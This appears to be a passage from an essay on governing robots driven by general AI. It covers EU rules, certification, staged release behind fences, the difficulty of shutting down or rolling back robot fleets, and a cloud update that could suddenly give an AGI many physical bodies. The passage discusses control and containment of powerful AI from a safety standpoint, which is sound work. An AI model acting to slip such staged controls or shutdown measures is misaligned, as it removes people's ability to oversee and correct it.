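The rules that Alt and colleagues describe concern how a robot behaves, not how general its intelligence is. Existing safety standards treat safety as a mechanical problem of preventing collisions with dangerous force, so most jobs in which a robot touches things currently require a fence or similar equipment between it and people. The European Union's AI Act classes most advanced physical AI as high-risk, which does not ban it but requires monitoring, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The EU has postponed these requirements until at least December 2027,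 and Alt and colleagues say there are no good technical solutions for meeting them yet.

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars are insufficient for highly autonomous robots that keep learning. They also say the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules overlap in confusing ways. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules about who is liable when a robot injures someone. Certification would suit a staged release because a regulator could require evidence from each stage before allowing the next. But engineers have no accepted method for certifying a controller that learned its behaviour from data.

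Putting robots behind fences could add a stage that Chalmers did not include. A fenced robot deals with real friction, real weight and its own physical body, but cannot hit anyone. This would expose many of the physical errors that a simulator hides, though not the errors that involve people. Developers could then let trained adults into the room, and children only much later. They would also need a way to go back a stage. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or changing a fleet of robots may mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes, so it would help to keep the number of robots small until late in the process.

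Any rule about when an AGI may have a body must also cover software updates. General models already control robots, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so its developer could replace the model without touching the machines. If a future update turned that model into an AGI, it would immediately have thousands of physical bodies, so any testing in a virtual body would have to happen before the update.
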